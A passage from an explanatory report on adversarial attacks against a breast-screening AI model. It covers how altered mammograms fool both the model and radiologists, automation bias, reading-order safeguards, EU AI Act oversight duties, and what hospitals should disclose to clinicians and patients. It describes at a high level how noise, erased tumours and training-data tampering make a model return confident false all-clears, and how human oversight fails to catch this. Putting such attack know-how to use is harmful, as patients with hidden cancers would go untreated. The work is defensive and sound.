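These errors were more about the patient than the image. If someone removes the cancer from an image, a model that finds no cancer has classified the image correctly. Judged by what the altered images were meant to show, the model performed better on them than on real ones (AUROC 0.94 versus 0.82). Hardening can't solve this problem, because even a perfect model would produce the result the attacker wanted.

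Five breast radiologists then marked each of 436 images, about half of them fake, as real, fake or unsure. They spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The researchers tried to train them by showing them 100 real images beside the fake versions, with a third image that displayed the difference. Nobody explained what to look for. The radiologists then judged 440 new images.

| Reader's experience | Fakes spotted before training | Fakes spotted after training | Real images recognised before | Real images recognised after |
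|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two readers spotted more fakes after the training, but only the one with 12 years' experience clearly became better at telling fakes from real images. The other, with 13 years' experience, mainly became more suspicious and rejected about half of the real images too. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting fakes. Zhou and colleagues still think better training could help, and they may be right, but a hospital shouldn't rely on a short course like this.

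Spending longer on each image didn't help much either. Before the training, the reader who spotted the most fakes was the fastest, at about seven seconds per image. The slowest took about 19 seconds and was right 53% of the time overall, where guessing would give about 50%.

### How many altered scans would get past both

The study tested the model and the radiologists separately. If their failures are independent, the share of altered scans that get past both is the model's failure rate multiplied by the reader's:

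best reader: 0.691 × (1 − 0.71) ≈ 20%

worst reader: 0.691 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 49%

So between 20% and 49% of the scans that the model had originally read correctly would deceive both the model and the reader. The result is worse when a cancer has been removed from the image. The model missed 95.5% of these cancers, and readers recognised only 24% to 68% of the images as fake, so 31% to 73% would deceive both. The readers' figures here are rough because they come from only 38 images.

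It is also optimistic to assume that the model and the reader make errors independently, because a skilful forgery probably fools both more often than a clumsy one does. If their errors overlapped as much as possible, 29% of all the altered scans would get past both the model and the best reader, and 69% would get past both the model and the worst reader.

The Radiological Society of North America's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists viewed X-rays, half of them made entirely by AI. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% identified AI-generated images when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Once they knew, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. Radiologists might do worse in a real clinic, where nobody asks them to look for fakes and almost every scan is genuine.

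Because fake images are rare, readers who look for them may also raise many false alarms for each one they catch. The best reader in the Pittsburgh study wrongly called 6% of real images fake. At that rate, a hospital that showed the reader one genuine image from each of 10,000 women would get about 600 false alarms. In an earlier session in which all 100 images were real, three of the five readers called at least 40% of them fake.

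The Pittsburgh readers, however, judged single images, at reduced resolution, without the patient's history. In practice, a radiologist has several views of each breast, earlier mammograms and clinical notes. An attacker who alters one view may leave the cancer visible in another, and notes that mention a lump should raise doubts about a clear scan. Earlier mammograms help reveal that an image belongs to a different woman, but they help less when an attacker removes a new cancer, because the altered scan will look like the healthy one from the last screening round.

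Oversight needs to be strongest when the model finds nothing, which is also when clinicians are most tempted to relax. If someone has altered an image to hide a woman's cancer, she goes home without further tests. A fake cancer added to an image is easier to correct, because the woman will normally have further scans and perhaps a biopsy before any treatment.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly suggested by an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

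| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, as a group, were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. These falls in accuracy probably overstate the harm in practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the field, points out that the AI was simulated, that it erred far more often than real systems do, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The experiment also compared bad advice with good advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any.

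*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a commercial model. Ten readers from the NHS breast-screening programme interpreted 60 cases unaided, and again six weeks later with the model. On the 14 cancers that the model had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the model to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also searched these scans slightly less actively.

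False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy cases that the model wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. False alarms may mislead less experienced readers more easily. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports that inexperienced readers rated 63% of healthy brain scans as unremarkable without false alarms but only 23% with them, while very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. So experience seems to protect clinicians better against false alarms than against a false all-clear.

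The NHS study was small, and every reader did the unaided round first. The model had missed these cancers without any attack, so many may have been hard to see. Radiologists might catch more cancers that noise has hidden from the model, because some would be obvious to a person. For the invented hospital, the earlier break-even calculation that allowed for radiologists assumed they would catch 60% of the extra cancers the original model missed under attack. If they caught only the 39%, the share of cancers that attackers would have to target before the hardened model became the better choice would fall from about 9% to about 6%.

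Training clinicians about AI doesn't remove the bias. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. The score covered all six cases, so the loss on the three with flawed advice was probably larger. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

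Warnings tied to a particular case look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors did a similar task with planted errors. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

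A hospital can't assume that this would work against an attacker. The errors were planted in the recommendations, so the three checking models weren't tested on altered patient data. An altered scan might fool them too. Showing the diagnostic model's confidence, which Dratsch proposed in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), is even weaker protection. An attacker can make a model both wrong and confident, as Finlayson and colleagues did with a photograph of a mole.

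### Whether clinicians lose skill

Oversight also depends on clinicians staying able to work without the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the best-known evidence that they may lose this ability, a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland. Four centres introduced a model that highlights polyps on the screen. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the model, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

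If the model caused that fall, it is a serious loss after three months of use. But the study wasn't randomised, the patients in the two periods differed somewhat, and the researchers didn't report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted that the number of colonoscopies had also risen, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the result. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

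A larger Norwegian trial found no statistically significant loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used a similar model. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before they had the model and in 27.2% after the researchers took it away. Inexperienced doctors did so in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the model and 36.3% after. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant.

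The Norwegian trial makes a large, rapid loss of skill seem less likely, but it can't exclude a smaller one. Both studies looked at finding polyps in live video, so a radiologist who reads mammograms with a model for ten years may be affected differently. Hospitals should measure this directly by having radiologists read some scans unaided and tracking their results.

### Ways to arrange the reading

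Clinicians shouldn't respond to automation bias by ignoring the model. Of the 140 studies reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), 121 reported benefits from combining clinicians with AI, though few measured what happened to patients. Hospitals need to keep those benefits while preserving a human opinion that an attack on the model can't influence.

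The invented hospital can estimate how much reading time each arrangement would take. HealthManagement's *Sharper Screening* describes an experiment in which radiologists took about 30 seconds per mammogram, with or without AI. At that speed, reading 10,000 women's mammograms once takes 83 hours. The hospital's model flags about 1,000 of those women, so a second look at each adds about eight hours. The last column applies the 71% and 39% from the NHS study, with results rounded to whole cancers, and assumes that the attacker used noise and left the cancers visible.

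| Arrangement | Radiologist hours per 10,000 women | Found, out of 10 cancers hidden from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read separately before seeing the output | 175 | 7 to 10 |
| One radiologist reads before seeing the output | 92 | 7 |
| One radiologist reads with the output on screen | 83 | 4 |
| A radiologist reads only the flagged scans | 8 | 0 |
| No routine review | 0 | 0 |

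These numbers are rough and leave out the time needed to settle disagreements, but they suggest that having the radiologist read first is a safeguard that takes little extra time, about eight hours a year. The radiologist forms an opinion before the model can influence it, and the hospital can still use the model's flags to find cancers that the radiologist missed. Reading order also affects how harshly mock jurors judge a radiologist. However, radiologists may hurry the first reading because they know the model will follow.

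Having radiologists read an image before they see the model's output helps catch a fooled model only if they don't then abandon their first opinion to agree with it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded an assessment and then saw the model's output. Some changed their grade because the output showed them something they had overlooked, which is its purpose. Others changed it because they trusted the model more than themselves. The software should therefore lock the first reading, and a radiologist who suspected cancer should not be able to drop that suspicion merely because the model found nothing. A colleague should decide those cases, although this would lead to some unnecessary recalls.

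The colleague should also read the scan before learning what anyone else thought. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert. If two radiologists see each other's conclusions, or both see the model's, the hospital may get little more than one independent opinion.

Many screening programmes want the model to replace one of two human readers. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* describes a retrospective NHS analysis of 115,973 scans, in which using AI as the second reader cut readings by about a third, from 288,616 to 195,983, and found more cancers. The strongest trial evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez reports that AI support also raised detection from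 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, without increasing the rate of cancers that appeared between screening rounds.

Those benefits are large, and a hospital would need a good reason to give them up, but neither result came from a test with deliberate attacks. A programme that replaces a human reader with a model loses a reading that adversarial noise can't corrupt, so it should at least have the remaining radiologist read the images without seeing the model's output.

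Reviewing only the flagged scans saves far more time than reviewing every scan and protects against false alarms, but it gives no protection against an attack that hides disease. The hospital could also review a random sample of the unflagged scans. If attackers hid three cancers in a year, a 5% sample would have a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and the radiologist would still have to recognise the cancer. Sampling is better for detecting widespread failure than for detecting a few targeted attacks.

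Some models already work without routine review. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease with no specialist checking its results. Its sensitivity was 87.2%. This may be sensible where the alternative is no screening. Without specialist review, the clinic depends on protecting the images, hardening the model and perhaps software that tries to detect attacks, and it shouldn't list clinician oversight among its safeguards.

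The hypothetical hospital should have one radiologist read every mammogram before seeing the model's output, and a second radiologist settle any disagreement between the first and the model. If it already has two radiologists read each mammogram, it should keep both until it has tested how well a single reader performs when the model wrongly clears a mammogram.

### What the overseer needs

Even a well-chosen reading order won't work if radiologists don't know how their particular model fails. They need to know, for instance, that an attack can make it give a wrong answer with high confidence on a scan that looks normal. A general warning isn't enough. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

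Radiologists also need access to the original data. Hospitals often send the model a copy of each scan while the radiologist reads from the hospital's own archive. If an attacker alters only the copy, even by painting out a cancer completely, the radiologist will still see the cancer. That protection disappears if the radiologist's screen shows the image that the model returned, or if the attacker altered the scan before the hospital copied it. Radiologists should therefore read from the archive at full resolution, with earlier scans and notes available, and should be able to request a fresh copy from the scanner.

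Managers can easily promise radiologists time for an independent reading and then take it away. If they expect the model to halve reading time and set the day's list accordingly, the radiologist has to rely on the model. Time alone won't expose a good forgery, as the slow readers in Pittsburgh showed, but a radiologist without time for an independent reading can't catch noise attacks either.

The software, as well as the policy, has to let clinicians overrule the model. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing requires a written explanation, busy clinicians will tend to agree. Sánchez supports having clinicians record their reasons for accepting as well as rejecting a recommendation, and the recommendation itself shouldn't count as a reason. Doing this for every healthy mammogram would take too long, but the hospital could require it whenever the first reading differs from the model's.

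The department needs a way to keep working without the model. If the hospital has used the model to cut its reading capacity by 44%, it can't switch the model off during a suspected attack without delaying women's results. It should keep enough trained readers, or an agreement to borrow them, to cover at least the most urgent patients. Regular sessions without the model would preserve readers' skills and show how long unaided reading takes.

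### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns several of these conditions into law. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build them into the product, specify them for the hospital to carry out, or both.

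The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 14 also requires that the system enable them to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

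This is a good list, but a hospital could follow it and still have weak oversight. The trial in Pakistan suggests that doctors can know AI's weaknesses and still follow its mistakes. Article 14 does not specify whether a clinician should read the scan before seeing the output, how long a reading should take, or how often overseers should catch an error. It requires two people to confirm certain matches made by remote biometric identification systems, but it does not require a person to check every diagnosis. Like the Act's rules on robustness, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. A hospital can adopt the useful parts now, and it should add a reading order and a test of whether its radiologists catch errors.

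### The objection that oversight is a formality

Critics can argue that human oversight mostly protects the manufacturer and the hospital rather than the patient and the clinician. The manufacturer sells a model with a warning that a doctor must confirm each result, and the hospital buys it to save the doctor's time. The doctor then confirms hundreds of results a day and rarely finds a reason to object. When the model fails, both organisations can point out that a qualified person approved the result.

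*Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, acknowledges that automation bias can weaken readers' oversight. Some failures are also invisible to any individual clinician. Sánchez describes a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals had adopted before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they had no good way to notice. A radiologist who receives a skilfully altered mammogram is in an even worse position, because even careful reading may not reveal the alteration.

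One can reply that these are reasons to fix oversight or stop claiming to have it, rather than to remove the clinician. When the NHS readers worked unaided, they found 71% of the cancers the model had missed, and removing them would mean finding none of those. Accountability may also make clinicians more careful, as Dratsch has suggested, although Strong and colleagues found that researchers have seldom tested accountability in practice.

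This reply works only if the hospital can show that its overseers catch errors. Sánchez proposes tracking how often clinicians disagree with the model and how well they perform without it, but nobody has yet validated these as safety measures. At the invented hospital, the overall disagreement rate could mislead. Each year its radiologists will overrule nearly 1,000 false alarms, while the original model, when not under attack, will miss only about six cancers, so the radiologists could appear independent even if they accepted every false all-clear.

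A more direct test is to occasionally add archived mammograms with known cancers to the reading list, each with a false all-clear from the model. Radiologists would have to agree to this in advance, and the hospital would have to keep the test cases out of patients' records. Radiologists who performed like the NHS readers would find about 14 of 20 such cancers if they read the mammograms before seeing the model's output, and about eight if they read them with the output on screen.

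Regular tests of the model are also useful, and the radiologist Paola Clauser recommends them in an editorial reported by Hall (2026) in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. But these tests don't check the people overseeing the model.

If radiologists fail the test with false all-clears, the hospital should give them more time or change the reading order. If it won't do either, it should describe the model as acting alone and judge the model's safety on that basis. The critics are largely right about scans whose medical content someone has altered before they reach the archive. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer should present the radiologist as the main protection against that attack, and the hospital needs to protect the images themselves.

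## What to tell clinicians and patients

Radiologists are more likely to notice when a model has been fooled if they know how it fails. The women whose mammograms they read have an interest in knowing whether a model is involved and what they can do if it is wrong. The hospital should therefore write for each group separately.

### What a radiologist can use

Since January 2025, US developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the main ones: who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, its performance, and how the developer will maintain it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026 under *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule from ONC, the federal office that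 runs the certification programme. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule are the proper safeguards for algorithms.

A large majority of public commenters opposed the change. Some replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. A radiologist who spends 30 seconds on a mammogram won't read 31 facts about the model, but a committee deciding whether to buy it needs all of them. The hospital should write these facts into its purchase contract and ask for them again with every update, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. The hypothetical hospital would probably have needed such a contract anyway, because it is buying a separate product and, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes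 to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the federal duty covered only tools that developers supplied as part of certified software.

In the EU, by contrast, Article 13 of the AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk systems to give hospitals instructions that include the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested for, and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. Where appropriate, the instructions must also include the system's performance for particular groups of people. Like the Act's other duties for medical devices, this one is due to apply from August 2028.

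All of this produces a file for the committee, but the radiologist needs a single page drawn from it. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants doctors to have enough information about such tools to make sound decisions, but that standard doesn't specify how much is enough.

The page should first state which patients and scans the model is intended for, and whether it suggests, sorts or decides. If the manufacturer tested it only on women over 50, a radiologist can give its result less weight for a 42-year-old. The page should then report performance on ordinary scans as counts for each group of patients. "15 of 20 cancers in the densest breasts" is more useful than "75%" because the reader can see how little evidence there is. With 20 cases, the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 94%.

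The page should then describe the robustness test and the model's known failures in terms of what a radiologist might see. For example, the wording should be "It may clear an obvious mass and report high confidence" rather than "Vulnerable to adversarial inputs", which doesn't help a radiologist recognise the failure.

The guidance for radiologists should end with what to do when the output looks wrong. The radiologist should go by their own reading, leave the scan and the output as they are, and tell a named person. Most of these reports will concern ordinary errors, mainly false alarms, and there could be many. Reporting therefore has to take seconds, and the hospital might ask radiologists to report only findings that seem obvious but the AI missed. Someone other than the radiologist should look for patterns in the reports.

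### Why "robustness-tested" can mislead

A manufacturer could truthfully describe a model as "robustness-tested" even if it failed every test. The term could also refer to tests with blurred scans or tests with deliberate attacks. A radiologist who takes it to mean "generally reliable" may trust a hardened model more on ordinary mammograms, even though the hardened model in the invented example performs worse on them than the original.

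Suppose the invented hospital had chosen the hardened model, and had then paid outside testers to attack a copy of it. An accurate statement for its radiologists might read:

> Read the mammogram before you open the model's result. The model marks possible cancers but cannot rule cancer out. We ran it on scans of 100 cancers from our own archive, and it flagged 87. It flagged 15 of the 20 cancers in the densest breasts, but 20 is too few to be sure how well it works for those women. When outside testers added invisible noise to the same scans, the model flagged 70. They did not test larger changes, such as an erased tumour or a rotated image, and could not rule out tampering with the model's training data. Tampering can make the model give a wrong result with high confidence. If the result does not fit what you see, go by your own reading, leave the scan and the result as they are, and call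 the imaging safety lead.

This leaves out the manufacturer's claim that 300 attacks had failed. The outside testers succeeded with a stronger attack, so the earlier count would falsely reassure people.

If the hospital keeps the original model and protects the images, as the earlier comparison favoured, the third paragraph should instead say that faint noise cut the cancers the model flagged from 90 to 10, and that the hospital relies on fingerprint checks to detect altered scans. Managers may not like showing that to staff, but it gives radiologists a concrete reason to read the scan first. Radiologists would also have good cause to be angry if they learned it only after an attack.

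### How much security detail to publish

Attackers could read the same statement. Adaptive attacks depend on knowing how a defence works, so a hospital might conclude that it should publish nothing.

However, secrecy protects less than it seems to. The insiders who worried Finlayson and colleagues can already submit scans and see the answers. If a defence works only while it is secret, a single former employee can defeat it by revealing how it works. Security engineers generally assume that an attacker will learn a system's design, so they try to make the system safe even then and keep only things like passwords and signing keys secret.

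Some details would help an attacker but be of little use to a radiologist, such as the model's internal settings, the altered scans that succeeded, the certified radius of each scan, and any unrepaired weakness. Only people who need these details to test or fix the system should have them. The hospital can tell every clinician the kind of attack tested, its limit, the result, the date and the tester's name, and publish a summary on its website. An attacker gains little from learning, for example, that a model flagged 70 of 100 altered scans.

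It is difficult to decide whom to tell about a weakness that clinicians have to work around. For example, scans that arrive on discs from other clinics may have no trustworthy fingerprint. The hospital can warn radiologists by labelling each of these scans "origin not verified" on the reading screen. This is better than announcing the weakness online, which would show attackers where to start, or keeping quiet, which would lead radiologists to trust these scans as much as any others.

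### Do doctors have a duty to tell patients?

Most ethicists who have written on the subject think doctors must tell patients when they use AI, and one group says that silence "may amount to a form of deceit". The philosopher Joshua Hatherley disagrees in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2024). His argument concerns tools that advise a clinician and do not keep learning once in use, which would include the invented hospital's model. He asks only whether it is wrong for a doctor to say nothing, not whether telling patients would be wise, so a hospital could accept his whole argument and still decide to tell them.

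One argument for a duty to disclose is that models can fail in new settings, treat some groups worse than others and be attacked, so patients should be able to decide whether to accept those risks. Hatherley replies that the danger from attacks is exaggerated. He regards them mainly as a tool for insurance fraud, and cites work in which simple detectors scored above 98% at telling altered images from genuine ones. He also observes that nobody expects doctors to warn patients about ransomware, even though it has already harmed some. He argues that hospitals should fix a model's other faults before using it, or not use it.

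His confidence in detectors is misplaced, because adaptive attacks have defeated them before. Fraud can also injure a patient if it leads to an unnecessary operation. But the comparison with ransomware is fair. No attack on a diagnostic model has been confirmed, and a woman who heard about the possibility at her screening appointment could do almost nothing with the information.

Fixing faults first is good advice for unsafe models, but every model still makes some errors after all reasonable repairs. Surgeons tell patients about the risks that an operation adds even when it is done well, but a diagnostic model may reduce a patient's risk. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening found more cancers with AI support than without it, so a warning that AI makes screening more dangerous could be false. Risk is therefore a weak reason to tell patients about a well-tested model that assists a radiologist,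 and a much stronger reason to tell them about one that acts alone or that the hospital has barely tested.

Another argument for disclosure is that AI use is material, meaning that it could reasonably affect a patient's decision. Hatherley replies, following the legal scholar Glenn Cohen, that doctors also draw on half-remembered lectures, journal articles and their last 30 patients without listing these for patients. He adds that patients' preferences can't determine what doctors must reveal, because in a homophobic society that rule would force gay doctors to disclose their sexuality.

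The point about preferences is convincing, but the analogy with lectures is weaker. In the NHS reading study, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers a model had missed when they could see its false all-clear. A remembered lecture rarely affects a single reading that much, and outsiders can't tamper with it. A model is also a product with a measurable error rate, which can be disclosed.

Ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm defend a right to refuse diagnosis by AI, which patients can't use if nobody tells them about it. They base it on a right to act on rational worries about the future, such as AI coming to control important institutions. Hatherley objects that this reasoning would let patients refuse almost anything, including the cost controls that American insurers place on care. He also thinks hospitals can't afford to run separate services with and without AI, especially once AI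 is built into scanners and heart monitors.

To let patients opt out of the AI, a hospital would need a second scanner if the AI is part of the scanner, but only a radiologist's time if the AI just reads finished mammograms. Even if 500 of the 10,000 women at the invented hospital asked for a reading without the model, those readings would take about four hours a year at 30 seconds each. They would take no extra time under the arrangement recommended earlier, because a radiologist already reads every scan before seeing the model's output. So that hospital can offer the choice even if Ploug and Holm are wrong that patients have a right to refuse AI.

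The autonomy argument for disclosing AI use is that a model contains value judgements, such as how many false alarms to accept for each cancer it finds, and that doctors can't explain its reasoning to patients. Hatherley answers that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that a doctor can still discuss the options with the patient. He also points out, correctly, that telling a patient an output came from an AI doesn't make the doctor any more able to explain it. His answer about values works better for choosing a treatment than for screening, where a woman usually gets a letter and never discusses the threshold with anyone. This gives the hospital a reason to publish how it set the threshold, but it doesn't show that each radiologist has a duty to raise it.

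### What surveys show about trust

Surveys do not clearly support the argument that doctors should disclose their use of AI because honesty builds trust. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine* (Shao, Scheideman and colleagues, 2026) reviews surveys in which some patients trusted doctors more for using AI and others trusted them less. In one, US adults were significantly less likely to trust or seek care from a doctor who advertised using it. That weakens another of Hatherley's objections, which relied on his 2024 statement that no evidence showed people avoiding doctors who use AI. However, advertising is different from a notice in a clinic, and respondents may have read it as a sign of the doctor's priorities.

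In an international survey that Shao and colleagues also cite, adults preferred AI with explanations and a doctor's oversight. In another, of 418 people with diabetes, 82% were willing to use a wearable device with AI if their clinician recommended it. These results suggest that a notice should explain what the doctor does as well as what the model does, but none of them shows what a woman would want to know before a mammogram.

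The risk of losing some trust in the short run is a poor reason for a hospital to avoid disclosure. Silence would preserve trust that patients might withdraw if they knew the facts, and the hospital would probably lose more trust if they found out after a missed cancer.

### Disclosure as a shield

Hatherley also warns that disclosure can protect the hospital and the manufacturer instead of the patient. If a patient has signed a form saying that AI can make mistakes, both can treat the next mistake as a risk the patient accepted. The form may also make it seem acceptable to use a model that nobody should have deployed.

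A woman may live two hours from the next hospital, and her local service may run every mammogram through a model and have too few radiologists to read any without it. If the service asks for her consent, she can agree or go without screening. Her signature would show only that she wanted a mammogram, but a lawyer could later claim it shows she chose to accept the model. Hatherley's warning is most persuasive in cases like this, and the argument that asking gives patients a chance to object has almost no force.

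The hospital should tell a patient that a model helped to clear her, even though she can't refuse its use. She can then ask whether a person also looked, mention the lump she had assumed the scan would show, or complain to a regulator. If she is diagnosed with cancer a year later, she will know to ask whether the model missed it. A plain notice therefore makes the hospital easier to hold to account, provided that the notice doesn't ask her to accept the risk. Because she can't protect herself by going elsewhere, the hospital has a greater duty to test the model and keep a radiologist involved.

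### Consent, notice and owning up to an error

Hospitals can avoid much of this trouble by separating consent from notice. Asking for consent makes sense only if the patient can refuse and still receive care. It is appropriate when a model will act alone and a clinician could do the job instead, or when the use is experimental. Notice only informs patients, and they should get it whenever a model can influence their result, even if there is no alternative. The AMA's *AI state advocacy and policy priorities* (2024) suggests scaling disclosure to the risk, with less for tools whose output a doctor independently checks and more for those that work without review. This is sensible as long as doctors actually check the output independently.

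After an error, affected patients need to know what happened to them and what treatment they need now. The hospital owes them this information regardless of anything they signed or any general warning about AI they read beforehand. Working out how to find and contact them is part of responding to an attack.

Many clinicians may not feel ready for that conversation. In *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, Popa, Gîndac and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 people in one Romanian hospital and university network, including clinicians, managers, lawyers and IT staff. Only 24.8% were familiar with the AI Act, while 67.9% were familiar with the EU's data protection law. Respondents correctly answered an average of 11.6 out of 20 questions about responsibilities after an AI error.

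Survey respondents who scored higher on knowledge of the rules also felt more able to explain, document and report an AI error to patients and the institution. The correlation was 0.49, or 0.41 after adjusting for their jobs. The survey was small and questioned people only once, so it can't show that teaching people the rules would make them more confident. A hospital could more simply give clinicians a short written explanation of the model and the name of someone who will join them when they speak to the patient.

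### What the law requires hospitals to tell patients

*California Assembly Bill 3030* (AGORA, 2024) applies only when a health provider uses generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. The message must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed it. A model that only scores mammograms is outside the law. An unreviewed letter, written by a language model, telling a woman that her mammogram is clear would be covered. Because of automation bias, a quick review might remove the need for a disclaimer without catching an error in the letter.

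The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in effect since September 2025, goes further by requiring practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients, even if they review everything it produces. Civil penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one. The statute does not specify how to tell patients, as the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out. This omission matters in screening, where the radiologist may never meet the patient and the hospital has to tell her.

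A second Texas law, HB 149, has applied since January 2026. It requires notice by the date of first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. The notice must be clear, prominent and in plain language, according to the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025). Only the state can enforce the law, so patients cannot sue under it. Providers get 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can sue them.

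Texas requires notice that a person "is interacting with" an AI system, but the scope of that rule is uncertain because a woman having a mammogram doesn't interact with the model that reads it. The Texas Medical Association uses that narrower wording. AGG's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says the law may reach almost any AI used in care. The difference matters little for diagnosis because S.B. 1188 requires disclosure there anyway. A Texas hospital can satisfy both readings with one written notice before the scan.

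Other states' laws mostly cover different uses of AI. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), Louisiana and Rhode Island now require notice when AI records or documents a visit, and Colorado, Maine and Rhode Island require consent for some uses of AI in recorded therapy sessions. Colorado also narrowed its general AI law in May 2026, exempting FDA-regulated devices and, for most purposes, providers covered by HIPAA.

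The EU's AI Act will give patients less information than hospitals. It requires that people be told a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them only for listed uses, which include emergency triage but not ordinary diagnostic devices. A separate rule covers systems that people use directly, such as symptom-checking chatbots. EU data protection law also requires that people be told about significant decisions that are fully automated, which could matter if a model cleared women without human review.

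None of the California or Texas provisions requires a provider to tell a patient that the AI was wrong or that the hospital chose a less sensitive model.

### Telling patients about a less sensitive model

If the invented hospital chose the hardened model, it would give up a little sensitivity for protection against attacks. Hospitals make many similar choices without telling patients, such as which scanner to buy or whether one or two radiologists should read each scan. A woman can't pick the other model, and the choice changes her risk by less than 2 in 10,000. It would be more useful for her to know that screening misses some cancers whichever model the hospital uses.

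Still, the hospital would be accepting some missed cancers in ordinary use on these women's behalf, and they are entitled to know this and object. It should discuss the decision with patient representatives before buying the model, and publish it with both sensitivity figures and its reasons. It should never advertise that its model is "protected against attacks" without mentioning the loss of sensitivity.

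Telling patients individually matters much more if the loss falls on one group. If all the extra misses were among the fifth of women with the densest breasts, their added risk would be 9 in 10,000, and they might be able to act on it, for example by asking about an ultrasound. If the hospital uses the hardened model for these women at all, it should tell them directly.

For everyone else, a few sentences with the appointment letter would be enough. At the invented hospital, where a radiologist reads every scan first, they might be:

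> A radiologist reads every mammogram here. A computer program then checks it for signs of cancer that the radiologist may have missed. Together they still miss some cancers, so you should see your doctor about any change in your breast, even after a clear result. You can ask us not to use the program. This will not delay your result, but you would lose the extra check. Having your mammogram here does not affect your rights if something goes wrong.

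## Deciding who is responsible when a fooled model harms a patient

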